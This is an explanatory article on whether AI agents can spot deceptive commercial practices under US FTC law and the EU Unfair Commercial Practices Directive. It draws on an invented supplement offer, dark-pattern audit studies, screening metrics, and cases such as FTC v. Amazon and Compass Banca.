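# Can AI agents recognize deceptive commercial practices as the law defines them?

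## What screening an offer for deception involves

Consumer protection law forbids sellers to mislead consumers. In the United States, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. European Union law bans a list of practices outright and judges most others by their likely effect on an average consumer. Screening an offer means checking an advertisement or sales page for anything that might mislead and deciding what to do about it. Officials, advertising platforms and careful shoppers have long done this by hand, and researchers and companies now use language models for parts of the work.

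A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Many current models also accept images, such as a screenshot of a web page. An agent is a language model that acts in steps. A surrounding program shows the model a page, the model chooses an action such as a click, and the program carries it out and returns the new page. This repeats until the task ends. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) built such an agent on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. The agent visited the websites of data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information, went through the forms Californians can use to request a copy of their data, and listed the manipulative features it found.

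In an invented example, a web page offers a sleep supplement under the headline "free 14-day trial". Small grey type adds that it then costs $59.95 a month until the customer cancels. A clock counts down from ten minutes, a label reads "only 3 left", and a price of $120 appears crossed out. The page also calls the supplement "clinically shown to improve sleep". Most of this could be honest, since sales do end, stock does run low, and some supplements are supported by clinical trials.

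### Three abilities

A person or machine screening this page may need three abilities. Recognition is noticing that the clock, the stock label and the grey type look like dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Legal judgment is deciding whether the page, together with the facts behind it, breaks a particular provision. Resistance is acting without being steered by the design, so that an agent sent to buy a sleep aid does not start the trial.

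Success at one of these does not show success at another. A model that can point out the countdown when a researcher asks about it may still sign up when told to shop. An agent with a strict budget may turn the offer down because $59.95 is too much, without noticing anything odd about the countdown. A model that applies the legal test correctly to a clear summary of the facts may overlook the grey line when it has to find the facts itself.

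Studies usually measure one ability at a time, and Sun and colleagues measured recognition. Their agent stopped before submitting any request, so the study did not test whether a site could lead it into a bad choice. Sun and colleagues present their results as descriptions of interfaces and draw no conclusion about who broke the law, a question enforcement officials care about a great deal. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners who work in or alongside European regulators. The title comes from an official at a consumer protection agency, to whom the mere mention of a dark pattern meant nothing.

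### Who screens, and what an error costs

A screening tool can flag an honest offer (a false alarm) or pass a deceptive one (a miss). How bad each error is depends on who uses the tool and what happens after a flag. A flag only marks a practice for review, while a finding is a conclusion by an authority or court that someone broke the law.

For an enforcement agency, an early false alarm mostly wastes staff time. Regulators have far more suspects than they can pursue; one official interviewed by Rossi and Parkin said they "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Accuracy is therefore secondary in the first screening, since a person will look again before anyone acts. It matters more once a case moves toward a fine, because the business can challenge the evidence in court. The harm from misses is harder to assess. An agency that pursues a small fraction of violations loses little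 by missing any single one, but a tool that always misses the same practice will skew the agency's priorities. The same official worried that agencies might target some practices simply because "some tools may be easier to build than others".

Marketplaces and advertising platforms act on enormous numbers of offers, mostly without a court, and they lose money both when they miss a deceptive offer and when they block an honest one. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described this trade-off at Meta in a November 2025 article, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to internal documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to those it suspected with less certainty. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspect advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of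 its revenue, a limit that included harmless ads blocked by mistake. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. A Meta spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

A bar of 95% produces few false alarms but many misses, and regulators can make the misses expensive. In December 2026 the European Commission said that Meta had done too little about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, which exposes the company to a fine of up to 6% of turnover (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). False alarms cause honest sellers to lose their accounts and sales. Google wrote in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* that its Gemini models had cut incorrect advertiser suspensions by 80% in 2025, when it suspended 24.9 million accounts. It did not say how many incorrect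 suspensions remained.

The consequences of a mistake are simplest when the agent works for the shopper. If it misses the grey line and the shopper forgets about the trial, the shopper pays $719.40 for the supplement over a year. If it wrongly distrusts the page, the shopper loses a decent offer and buys elsewhere. The agent's task is easier than an agency's in one respect, because it can reject an offer on suspicion without making a finding. But if millions of people use the same agent, an honest seller whom it distrusts loses customers and has nobody to complain to.

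### Rules and standards

The crossed-out $120 shows why some legal questions suit a machine better than others. A rule defines the forbidden conduct in advance, while a standard requires a judgment in each case. The European Union has a rule for crossed-out prices. Article 6a of *Directive 98/6/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), added in 2019, requires any announced price cut to show the "prior price", meaning the lowest price the trader applied during a period of at least 30 days before the cut. The United States has a standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, accepts a former price under its *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1967) if the seller offered the product at that price regularly, openly and in good faith "for a reasonably substantial period of time".

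Suppose the supplement cost $59.95 until twenty days before the sale, then $120, and then $59.95 again. Under the directive, $120 cannot serve as the prior price because the lowest price in the preceding 30 days was $59.95. Under the FTC's guides, someone has to decide whether twenty days is a reasonably substantial period. The guides treat it as plainly false when a retailer raises the price of a $7.50 pen to $10 for a few days in order to "cut" it back, but they set no number of days, and the seller's habits and motives also count.

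A program can apply Article 6a's prior-price rule by comparing numbers, and anyone can check the answer. Training material on the European Training Platform, an EU site for legal professionals, says that one benefit of Article 6a is that clear rules on the prior price make it easier for authorities to control price reductions. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes computer-checked law as a training signal for legal AI, lists deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules among the parts of law that suit formal treatment, and distinguishes them from reasonableness standards. It suggests that even for a standard, a machine could check that an argument covers every required factor, though this would not show whether the argument weighs them well.

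To apply the rule, a tool needs the price history from another source, because the page does not show it. It also needs a list of national variants, because EU countries may adopt different provisions for perishable goods, products less than 30 days on the market and discounts that grow in stages.

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) recounts the legal economist Louis Kaplow's observation that rules take more effort to write than standards but less to interpret. Rules also miss what their drafters did not foresee. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that 23% broke the company's policies, while the other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to the documents in the Reuters article on the Pulitzer Prizes site. These included offers of 80% off a designer brand that looked too good to be true.

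Some models have applied a legal standard as reliably as a rule. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that earlier researchers had given to 61 US federal judges, in which a court must choose between the laws of two states after a car accident. One version used a rule (apply the law of the place of the accident) and the other a standard (apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case). GPT-5 reached the designated answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The judges reached it 52% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did better on the rule, but GPT-4.1 always got the standard right and the rule wrong.

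The case was written so that the standard had one correct answer, the law of the state where both parties lived, though Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who chose otherwise was necessarily wrong. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can follow a standard when precedent points one way. Precedent often gives no such clear direction on "reasonably substantial" or "reasonable consumer." *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 language models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but clustered much more tightly. Asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, most models answered 24. A model that does this has turned a standard into a fixed rule, and it might apply a similar cutoff to a supplement seller's twenty-day price.

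### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers score a screening tool by comparing its flags with labels that people have given to the same offers. If reviewers marked 20 of 100 offers as deceptive and the tool flagged 25, researchers would check how many of those 25 are among the 20 that reviewers marked.

| | Reviewers marked it deceptive | Reviewers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged it | 15 | 10 |
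| Tool passed it | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67. Accuracy is 85%, but a tool that flagged nothing would reach 80% on these offers, so studies of rare faults should not report accuracy alone.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. Here the tool is one labeler and the reviewers together are the other. They agree on 85 of the 100 offers. If each had assigned labels at random, at their own rates of 25% and 20% yes, they would be expected to agree on 65 offers, with 5 labeled yes and 60 labeled no. Kappa is therefore (85 − 65) / (100 − 65), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

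Similar F1 scores can hide differences in precision and recall that matter to the user. When Sun and colleagues added an auditor's role to their agent's instructions, recall rose from 60% to 73% and precision fell from 61% to 50%, while F1 barely changed. An agency looking for leads might accept more false flags to catch more dark patterns, but a platform that suspends sellers based on a flag should not. The researchers' best instructions, which included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, raised precision to 88% and recall to 74%. These scores exclude runs in which the agent failed to complete its task, about 13% of runs on the sites that people had also labeled. If the sites in the failed runs had dark patterns at the same rate as the others, the agent found closer to 65% of all the dark patterns.

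Researchers call the labels they score against "ground truth". The name fits a label on "only 3 left", because a stock record could show whether the label was true. No such record exists for the grey line, so somebody has to judge whether it was too small and too faint. Patel and colleagues write that legal reasonableness "typically lacks any connection to ground truth".

In the data-broker study, two annotators judged whether each site violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity and, if so, how it hindered the user, so the benchmark itself depends on applying a standard. Their kappa was 0.52 on the first 20 sites. They discussed their disagreements, labeled 20 more, and reached 0.74, after which one of them labeled the remaining 60 alone. Kappa measures only agreement, so the increase doesn't show whether discussion made them more accurate. The agent's 88% precision therefore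 means that 88% of its flags matched these annotators' judgments, and a third careful person might have agreed with the agent on some of the other 12%. Court rulings would make a firmer benchmark, but they cover few designs, and one official interviewed by Rossi and Parkin found that "case law is never as clear cut as we want it to be".

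## The United States test: deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to the chairman of a House committee. The FTC drew the definition from its own past cases, over the dissent of two commissioners, and applied it in 1984 in *Cliffdale Associates*, a case about a device that supposedly saved fuel.

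Deception has three elements. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the misleading point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Unfairness has its own test, and an offer can be unlawful under either.

### What the seller conveyed

An express claim means what its words mean, so there is no need to argue over whether the seller made it. To identify an implied claim, the FTC looks at the entire document, which phrases stand side by side, and the kind of claim and sale involved. On a Listerine label, for example, "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" appeared just before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. In 1975 the FTC found that the two lines together conveyed the false message that Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

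An omission is deceptive when the missing fact would have kept the rest of the offer from misleading people. A car dealer can mislead buyers this way without saying anything false. Buyers of a nearly new used car priced close to list will assume that it had an ordinary past, and in a 1975 case the FTC held that a dealer misleads them by hiding a past that lowers the car's value. But an omission is not deceptive merely because the missing fact would have helped the buyer.

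Some omissions can't be detected from the page alone. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) describes a policy the FTC proposed in August 2026 on sellers who secretly set prices by what they think each customer will pay. Under the proposal, sellers who do this without disclosing the practice and the kinds of data they use could be breaking the FTC Act. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that shoppers expect a listed price to be the same for everybody. A tool that loads the page once gets only one ordinary price, so it could miss the omission.

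The word "practice" extends the test to conduct such as bait and switch, in which a seller advertises a product without genuinely intending to sell it. Whatever form the practice takes, the test is whether the seller's behavior is likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to show that any customer was actually deceived.

### When officials may trust their own reading

For many implied claims, the FTC relies on its own reading of the advertisement. When that is not enough, it needs extrinsic evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, a survey, or a copy test, in which people look at the advertisement and report what they took from it. In its 1976 *Leonard Porter* decision, the FTC dismissed a complaint against companies that sold unmarked souvenirs in Alaska. Its lawyers had argued that tourists would think Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand. The commissioners could not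 tell from looking at the souvenirs whether buyers would think so, and they had no evidence from buyers.

The best-known court decision on this point is *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). Kraft had advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. The FTC read the advertisements as implying that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, although processing removed roughly 30% of the calcium. Kraft argued that the FTC needed consumer evidence to find an implied claim, but the appeals court held that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned reading if the claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement.

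A language model could plausibly recognize an implied claim that is plain enough for a commissioner to read from the advertisement. When a claim is less plain, the law does not accept a commissioner's impression as proof, and it would be odd to accept a model's. This division is only rough in practice, because the FTC also had other evidence of the meaning, sometimes surveys, in the cases it cited as examples of reading a claim from the advertisement. It considers any such evidence that the seller offers.

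### The consumer acting reasonably

Sellers are responsible only for reasonable misunderstandings. In 1963 the FTC observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker does not deceive them by selling Danish pastry made in America. A reading can be reasonable even if most buyers, or the most sophisticated ones, do not share it. A material practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive, though the 1983 statement gives no percentage for "significant". If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

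The legal question is whether any reading of an advertisement that a sizable group could reasonably take is false. A language model asked what an advertisement means will usually give the most likely reading, so a screening tool has to produce several readings and judge how many people would adopt each, and how reasonably. Judging the readings is harder than producing them, and researchers have tested whether models can stand in for consumers in making these judgments.

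When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond to the offer. It expects terminally ill people to be more susceptible to exaggerated cure claims, and doctors to read a drug advertisement with professional knowledge. In a case about a weight-loss product, it considered that many people who want to lose weight hate dieting, so a promise of weight loss without dieting is unusually tempting to them. Whether a group counts as a special audience depends on the facts of the case.

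The FTC judges the net impression, the message that an advertisement conveys as a whole. An accurate sentence in the body text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In a 1962 case against the retailer Giant Food, the FTC agreed with its examiner that few if any readers would read the fine print. Correcting the impression before the customer pays does not always help either, because the seller may already have broken the law if deception secured the first contact.

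Fine print is sometimes enough to keep an ad from being deceptive. In a case against Litton, the microwave oven maker, the FTC ruled that small type could not cure a headline that misdescribed whom Litton had surveyed, but that it was good enough for a detail "of only limited relevance". In a case about a prize contest, the body text corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading it. When the FTC ruled that no wording could cure the slogan "Instant Tax Refund", an appeals court overturned that part of the decision.

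Measuring font size and contrast is not enough. A program must also determine how much the qualification matters and whether the buyer has to go through it to continue. The FTC lists similar questions for its staff: how clear the claim is, how conspicuous the qualification is, how important the missing information is, whether buyers could find it elsewhere, and how familiar the public is with the product.

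Puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, generally does not count as deceptive, and neither do subjective claims about taste or smell. But context can lead buyers to believe an exaggeration. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that no one takes the word "miracle" seriously in advertising. The FTC replied that, alongside the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to think the antenna was better than others. The FTC is also slower to sue over cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them.

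### Materiality

In most cases the FTC presumes materiality rather than measuring it with a survey. It presumes that express claims are material because, as the Supreme Court reasoned, a business would not normally pay to advertise something it thought consumers did not care about. It also presumes materiality when the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need an omitted fact, and when evidence shows that the seller meant to make an implied claim. Claims about health, safety, cost, purpose or effectiveness are usually material too.

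The seller may try to rebut any of these presumptions. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need evidence of materiality, such as a survey, credible testimony, or a price difference. If people pay more for a branded painkiller because they think it contains something better than aspirin, the price difference is evidence that the belief matters to them. The consumer's preference need not be sensible. The FTC treats a finding of materiality as a finding that injury is likely, so it need not prove a loss separately.

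Of the three elements, materiality would be the easiest for a program to handle. Sorting a claim as express or implied, or as being about cost or health, is a classification task, and for most claims on a sales page, the category determines whether the claim is material.

### Evidence for claims, and intent

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for its objective claims. The FTC's theory is that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. A seller without grounds therefore misleads buyers about this, even if the product works. Someone reading the page can identify the claim but can't check the grounds, which are in the seller's files.

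The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, explains how a company can adopt a deceptive design by accident. Companies often show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that gets more sign-ups. If a designer swaps the positions of "yes" and "no" and more people join the mailing list, the new version may have won only because it confused them. The design can be unlawful even if nobody at the company intended or noticed the confusion.

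Proof of intent still helps the FTC. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and, as with materiality, it needs less proof when an implied claim was deliberate. A screening tool can ignore motive when it looks for suspects, but the agency that takes over the case will want evidence of it, such as the company's emails.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unlawful without misleading anybody if it is unfair. Congress defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC has to establish all three parts.

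Home insulation shows how unfairness differs from deception. Before the FTC made its rule, manufacturers had no standard way to measure how well insulation worked. A buyer who saw no false statements could still choose badly, because there was no common figure to compare. The FTC required sellers to disclose a figure from a specified test, and justified the general requirement by arguing that buyers could not reasonably avoid the harm.

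Billing people who never agreed to pay is another example, and several courts have held it unfair. Customers lose money, they can't avoid a charge they don't know about, and the practice has no obvious benefit that could outweigh the harm. Most designs on a sales page are harder to judge. An automatic renewal harms people who forget about it and saves trouble for people who want it. The balance depends on how many of each there are, which the page doesn't show and the seller may not know.

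### Rules for subscriptions and fees

The FTC can bring a case on the general test alone, but for subscriptions Congress has replaced parts of the judgment with specific duties. The legal term is "negative option", a sale in which the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to a charge. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is one kind. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA, covers these sales on the internet, as the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) sets out. A seller must

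- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before it obtains the customer's billing information,
- obtain the customer's express informed consent before it charges them, and
- provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

These duties mix rules with standards. Applying "clearly and conspicuously" and "simple" takes judgment, but a program can check "before" by going through a checkout and recording whether the price terms or the card fields came first.

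In January 2026 the FTC accused JustAnswer, a website that sells answers from experts, of a practice similar to the supplement offer. The FTC alleged that JustAnswer advertised access for $1 to $5 and charged monthly fees of up to $125 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). It also alleged that the monthly fee appeared in smaller type than the surrounding text, between the card fields and the confirmation button.

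In October 2024 the FTC went further and adopted its "click to cancel" rule, which covered negative options in every medium and required cancellation to be at least as easy as signing up. Sellers had to disclose the amount of each charge, the deadline for avoiding it and where to find the cancellation mechanism, and most could prove consent with a check box. On 8 July 2025, six days before sellers had to comply, the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down on procedural grounds. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives that the law requires for rules with a large economic effect.

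The ruling revived the previous version, from 1973, which covers only plans like the old book clubs, where the company announces a product and ships it unless the member declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that 25 sellers were subject to it. Complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice, which requests comments before any rule text is proposed. It asked, among other things, whether a seller acts unfairly by answering a request to cancel with a discount offer. Comments closed on 13 April. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), the FTC could then propose a rule, propose narrower amendments or drop the matter. As of early December, no proposed rule appears to have followed. Some states have their own laws, and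 New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026). A screening tool for the United States therefore needs to account for where the customer lives.

Payment companies also have rules, and some are easier to check than the federal ones. Rijo writes that since April 2020, Visa has required merchants offering free trials to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge.

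The FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, in force since May 2025, requires sellers to show the total price, including mandatory fees, from the start. It applies only to live-event tickets and short-term lodging. In other industries, the FTC uses the general test. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that in early October 2026 the FTC sued a contact lens retailer and settled with a group of car dealers over advertised prices that left out mandatory fees, and warned 24 health care companies that failing to disclose a price may be deceptive. In March 2026 the FTC began work on a possible rule about fees in rental housing, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026).

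Some scholars think such specific rules do more harm than good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology are brittle, and that general principles such as the law of fraud adapt better. The 1973 rule fits this argument well, since sellers moved to other kinds of subscription and left the rule covering only 25 companies. ROSCA fits it badly, because its few definite duties allowed the FTC to win an important part of its largest subscription case before trial.

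### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and making it hard to cancel, in breach of the FTC Act and ROSCA. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), the idea of "clarifying" the enrollment process was rejected in an internal memorandum because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. The FTC also said that Amazon named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic.

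On 17 September 2025, a few days before the trial, Judge John Chun decided some of the questions without a jury, which a judge may do when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to resolve. He ruled that Amazon violated ROSCA by collecting customers' billing information before it disclosed the material terms of Prime. Amazon had argued that its terms were "ubiquitous" on its website and in its advertising. The judge relied on images of the checkout and wrote that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon", as quoted in Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*. Amazon also argued that it disclosed the terms at the same moment that it obtained consent to use the billing information, but the judge found this at odds with the text of the statute, according to Courthouse News.

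The judge did not decide whether Amazon offered a simple way to cancel. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), a law firm's account, reports that customers who clicked the "End Membership" button had to confirm their choice three more times to cancel. The judge thought jurors could disagree about whether the process was simple even if they agreed on the number of steps.

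The jury never reached a verdict, because the parties settled for $2.5 billion three days after the trial began on 22 September. Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million people. Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime, to replace one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must also disclose the cost, the dates of charges and the renewal terms during enrollment, let people cancel by the method they used to join, and pay for an independent supervisor. Amazon said it had already made these changes, some of them years before, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

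The case is less useful for testing a screening tool than its size suggests. The court made a finding about the order of two steps in a checkout, which a web agent could have documented with screenshots. Neither the court nor the settlement established that the enrollment pages would mislead a reasonable consumer or that the cancellation process was too hard.

The case also shows why the FTC prefers to rely on a specific law. Until 2021, it often obtained refunds through a provision of the FTC Act that authorizes injunctions, but the Supreme Court ruled that year that the provision does not allow monetary awards. A violation of ROSCA is treated as a violation of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek civil penalties as well as refunds.

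### The supplement offer under the test

The table applies the three elements of deception to each part of the invented supplement page. "Presumed" means that the FTC would start by assuming the point is material.

| Part of the page | What it conveys | Whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer | Whether it is material |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free 14-day trial", with the $59.95 charge in small grey type | Read off the page | Inferred from the layout; consumer evidence if the case is close | Presumed (cost) |
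| Ten-minute countdown | Inferred: the offer ends at zero | Outside evidence: what happens at zero | Inferred, or proved from the seller's intent |
| "Only 3 left" | Read off the page | Outside evidence: stock records | Presumed (express claim) |
| Crossed-out $120 | Inferred: a genuine former price | Outside evidence: price history | Presumed (cost) |
| "Clinically shown to improve sleep" | Read off the page | Outside evidence: the seller's studies | Presumed (express claim, health) |

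Most of the entries that need outside evidence are in the middle column. The page shows what the seller claims, and the FTC's presumptions settle most of the materiality question. But for four of the five items, whether the claim misleads depends on a fact that the seller knows and the reader does not.

The trial is the exception, because all the relevant facts are in view. The seller would say that the headline is true, the price is on the page, and everybody knows free trials turn into subscriptions. But a hurried reader takes in the headline, and a charge of $59.95 a month is an important detail. The FTC would probably think it could judge the net impression without a survey. A model could make the same inference, but like a careful official, it could easily err by reading the grey line more attentively than customers do.

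If the seller aimed the offer at people with chronic insomnia, the FTC might ask how it would affect an ordinary person with that condition, who may be more inclined to believe the sleep claim and start a trial. The advertising account would show whom the seller targeted, but the page might not.

ROSCA is more mechanical to apply. The grey line states the price and that charges continue until the customer cancels, but it omits how to cancel, which the FTC counts among the key terms a seller must disclose before the customer agrees. A tool can notice that omission, but it then has to follow the checkout to see whether the missing term appears before the card fields. Somebody has to subscribe and try to cancel to learn whether cancellation is simple.

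Proving unfairness takes the most outside evidence. A year of unnoticed charges for a sleep supplement is a substantial loss. Whether customers could reasonably have avoided it depends on how many saw the grey line, whether the seller sent a reminder before the trial ended, and how cancellation works. Someone must then weigh the harm against the free trial's benefit to people who tried the supplement, disliked it and canceled in time.

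## The European Union test: banned practices and the average consumer

If the supplement seller also aims its page at customers in Italy or Poland, EU law applies, wherever the company is based. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which covers how businesses promote and sell to consumers before, during and after a sale. A directive takes effect through national laws, so an Italian court applies Italy's version. But in most areas those laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the UCPD, and the Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on its meaning.

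An official can work through the UCPD as a series of questions:

1. Does the practice match an entry on the blacklist in Annex I?
2. Does it mislead, through what the trader says or does (Article 6) or leaves out (Article 7)?
3. Is it aggressive (Articles 8 and 9)?
4. Does it break the general clause in Article 5, which catches whatever the other provisions miss?

One "yes" makes the practice unlawful, and the official can stop there. In 2013 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian travel agency whose brochure said that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had broken their promise of exclusivity, so the brochure was wrong even though the agency had been careful. The Court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader took proper care; care matters only under the general clause.

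### The blacklist

The practices in Annex I are unfair in all circumstances, so an official who finds a match does not have to show that the practice would affect anybody. The original list had 31 entries. A 2019 directive added four, on paid search rankings, event tickets bought by bots, and customer reviews. A 2024 directive added twelve, mostly on environmental claims and how long products last, and these have applied since September 2026.

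Two entries matter most for the supplement page. Entry 7 bans falsely stating that a product, or particular terms for it, will be available only "for a very limited time", in order to get an immediate decision and leave consumers too little time to make an informed one. Entry 20 bans describing a product as free if the consumer has to pay anything beyond the unavoidable cost of responding to the offer and collecting the item or having it delivered.

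The Court of Justice has read the list of banned practices strictly. In a 2012 case, British companies had told people they had won prizes, then made them pay for a phone call or a letter to claim them. The Court held that the entry on prizes covers any cost, even the price of a stamp, however small compared with the value of the prize. A court applying this entry therefore does not have to decide whether a sensible person would mind the cost.

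### Misleading and aggressive practices

When no entry fits, the practice is unlawful only if it is likely to change a consumer's "transactional decision". The UCPD defines this as any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a right under the contract. Deciding to do nothing also counts, for example when a customer lets a subscription continue. In another 2013 case, the Court included closely related decisions, such as entering a shop. Clicking through from an advertisement to a sales page seems similar.

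A misleading action either gives false information or presents true information in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer. It must concern a listed subject, such as the product's availability, benefits, price or any price advantage, and must be likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. This last requirement resembles materiality in US law, but the UCPD has no equivalent of the FTC's presumption that an express claim is material.

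A misleading omission leaves out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or gives it unclearly, ambiguously or too late. The UCPD lists the information that counts as material once an advertisement gives enough detail about a product and its price for someone to buy it. The list includes the main characteristics, the seller's identity and the full price with taxes. A program can check whether each item appears on the page, but deciding whether small grey type is "unclear" takes judgment.

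Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Article 9's factors include the timing and persistence of the pressure, and "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract. A cancellation process with many screens could fall under this article, and an official would have to decide how many are too many.

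### The general clause

The general clause, as EU Monitor summarizes it, covers a practice only if the practice is contrary to the requirements of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behavior of the average consumer.

Professional diligence is the special skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect from a trader, in keeping with honest market practice and good faith in the trader's field. A practice materially distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

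A language model could easily write a paragraph on either condition, but it may misjudge honest market practice, which depends on what decent firms in the trade do. A model that learned about web shops from the web may have learned that countdown clocks are normal. Some scholars would settle part of the question by definition. In May, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, recommended a concept of "digital professional diligence", under which a trader that exploits its advantages over consumers online would fall short.

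### The average consumer and *Compass Banca*

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the legal formula quoted in *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The UCPD's preamble adds that social, cultural and linguistic factors matter, and that "the average consumer test is not a statistical test". Courts and authorities must use their own judgment to determine the typical reaction. A survey, and presumably a poll of simulated shoppers, can inform that judgment but can't replace it.

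The EU test is based on the typical consumer's reaction, so a mistake made by only a minority of consumers counts for less than under the American test, which can be met when a practice misleads a significant minority. The exception is a minority that EU law protects separately.

The UCPD protects such groups in two ways. If the trader directs a practice at a particular group, the official judges it by the average member of that group. Article 5(3) also covers practices that are not aimed at anyone in particular. The same test applies if a practice is likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable group, whose members are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Ordinary advertising exaggeration remains lawful.

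The standard description of the average consumer is hard to reconcile with research on how people choose. Countdown clocks and pre-ticked boxes also influence well-informed people. If the legal test were based on a perfectly careful buyer, courts would find little wrong with a design that exploits haste.

An Italian case brought this problem to the Court of Justice. Compass Banca, a consumer lender, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, called this an aggressive practice. The concern was framing, the tendency of people's preferences to change with how options are presented. Customers who saw the two products side by side might think they needed the insurance to get the loan. The Italian court that heard the bank's challenge asked whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect research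 on "bounded rationality", which studies how people decide with limited information and attention.

The Court answered in November 2024 and kept the old definition. But according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), which summarizes the ruling, a reasonably well-informed consumer can still make impaired decisions, and authorities may take cognitive biases into account. The Court added that the risk of a bias does not by itself mean that a practice materially distorts behavior. It also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance at the same time is not always aggressive or even unfair. An authority therefore has to show in each case that the offer was likely to distort the average consumer's decision.

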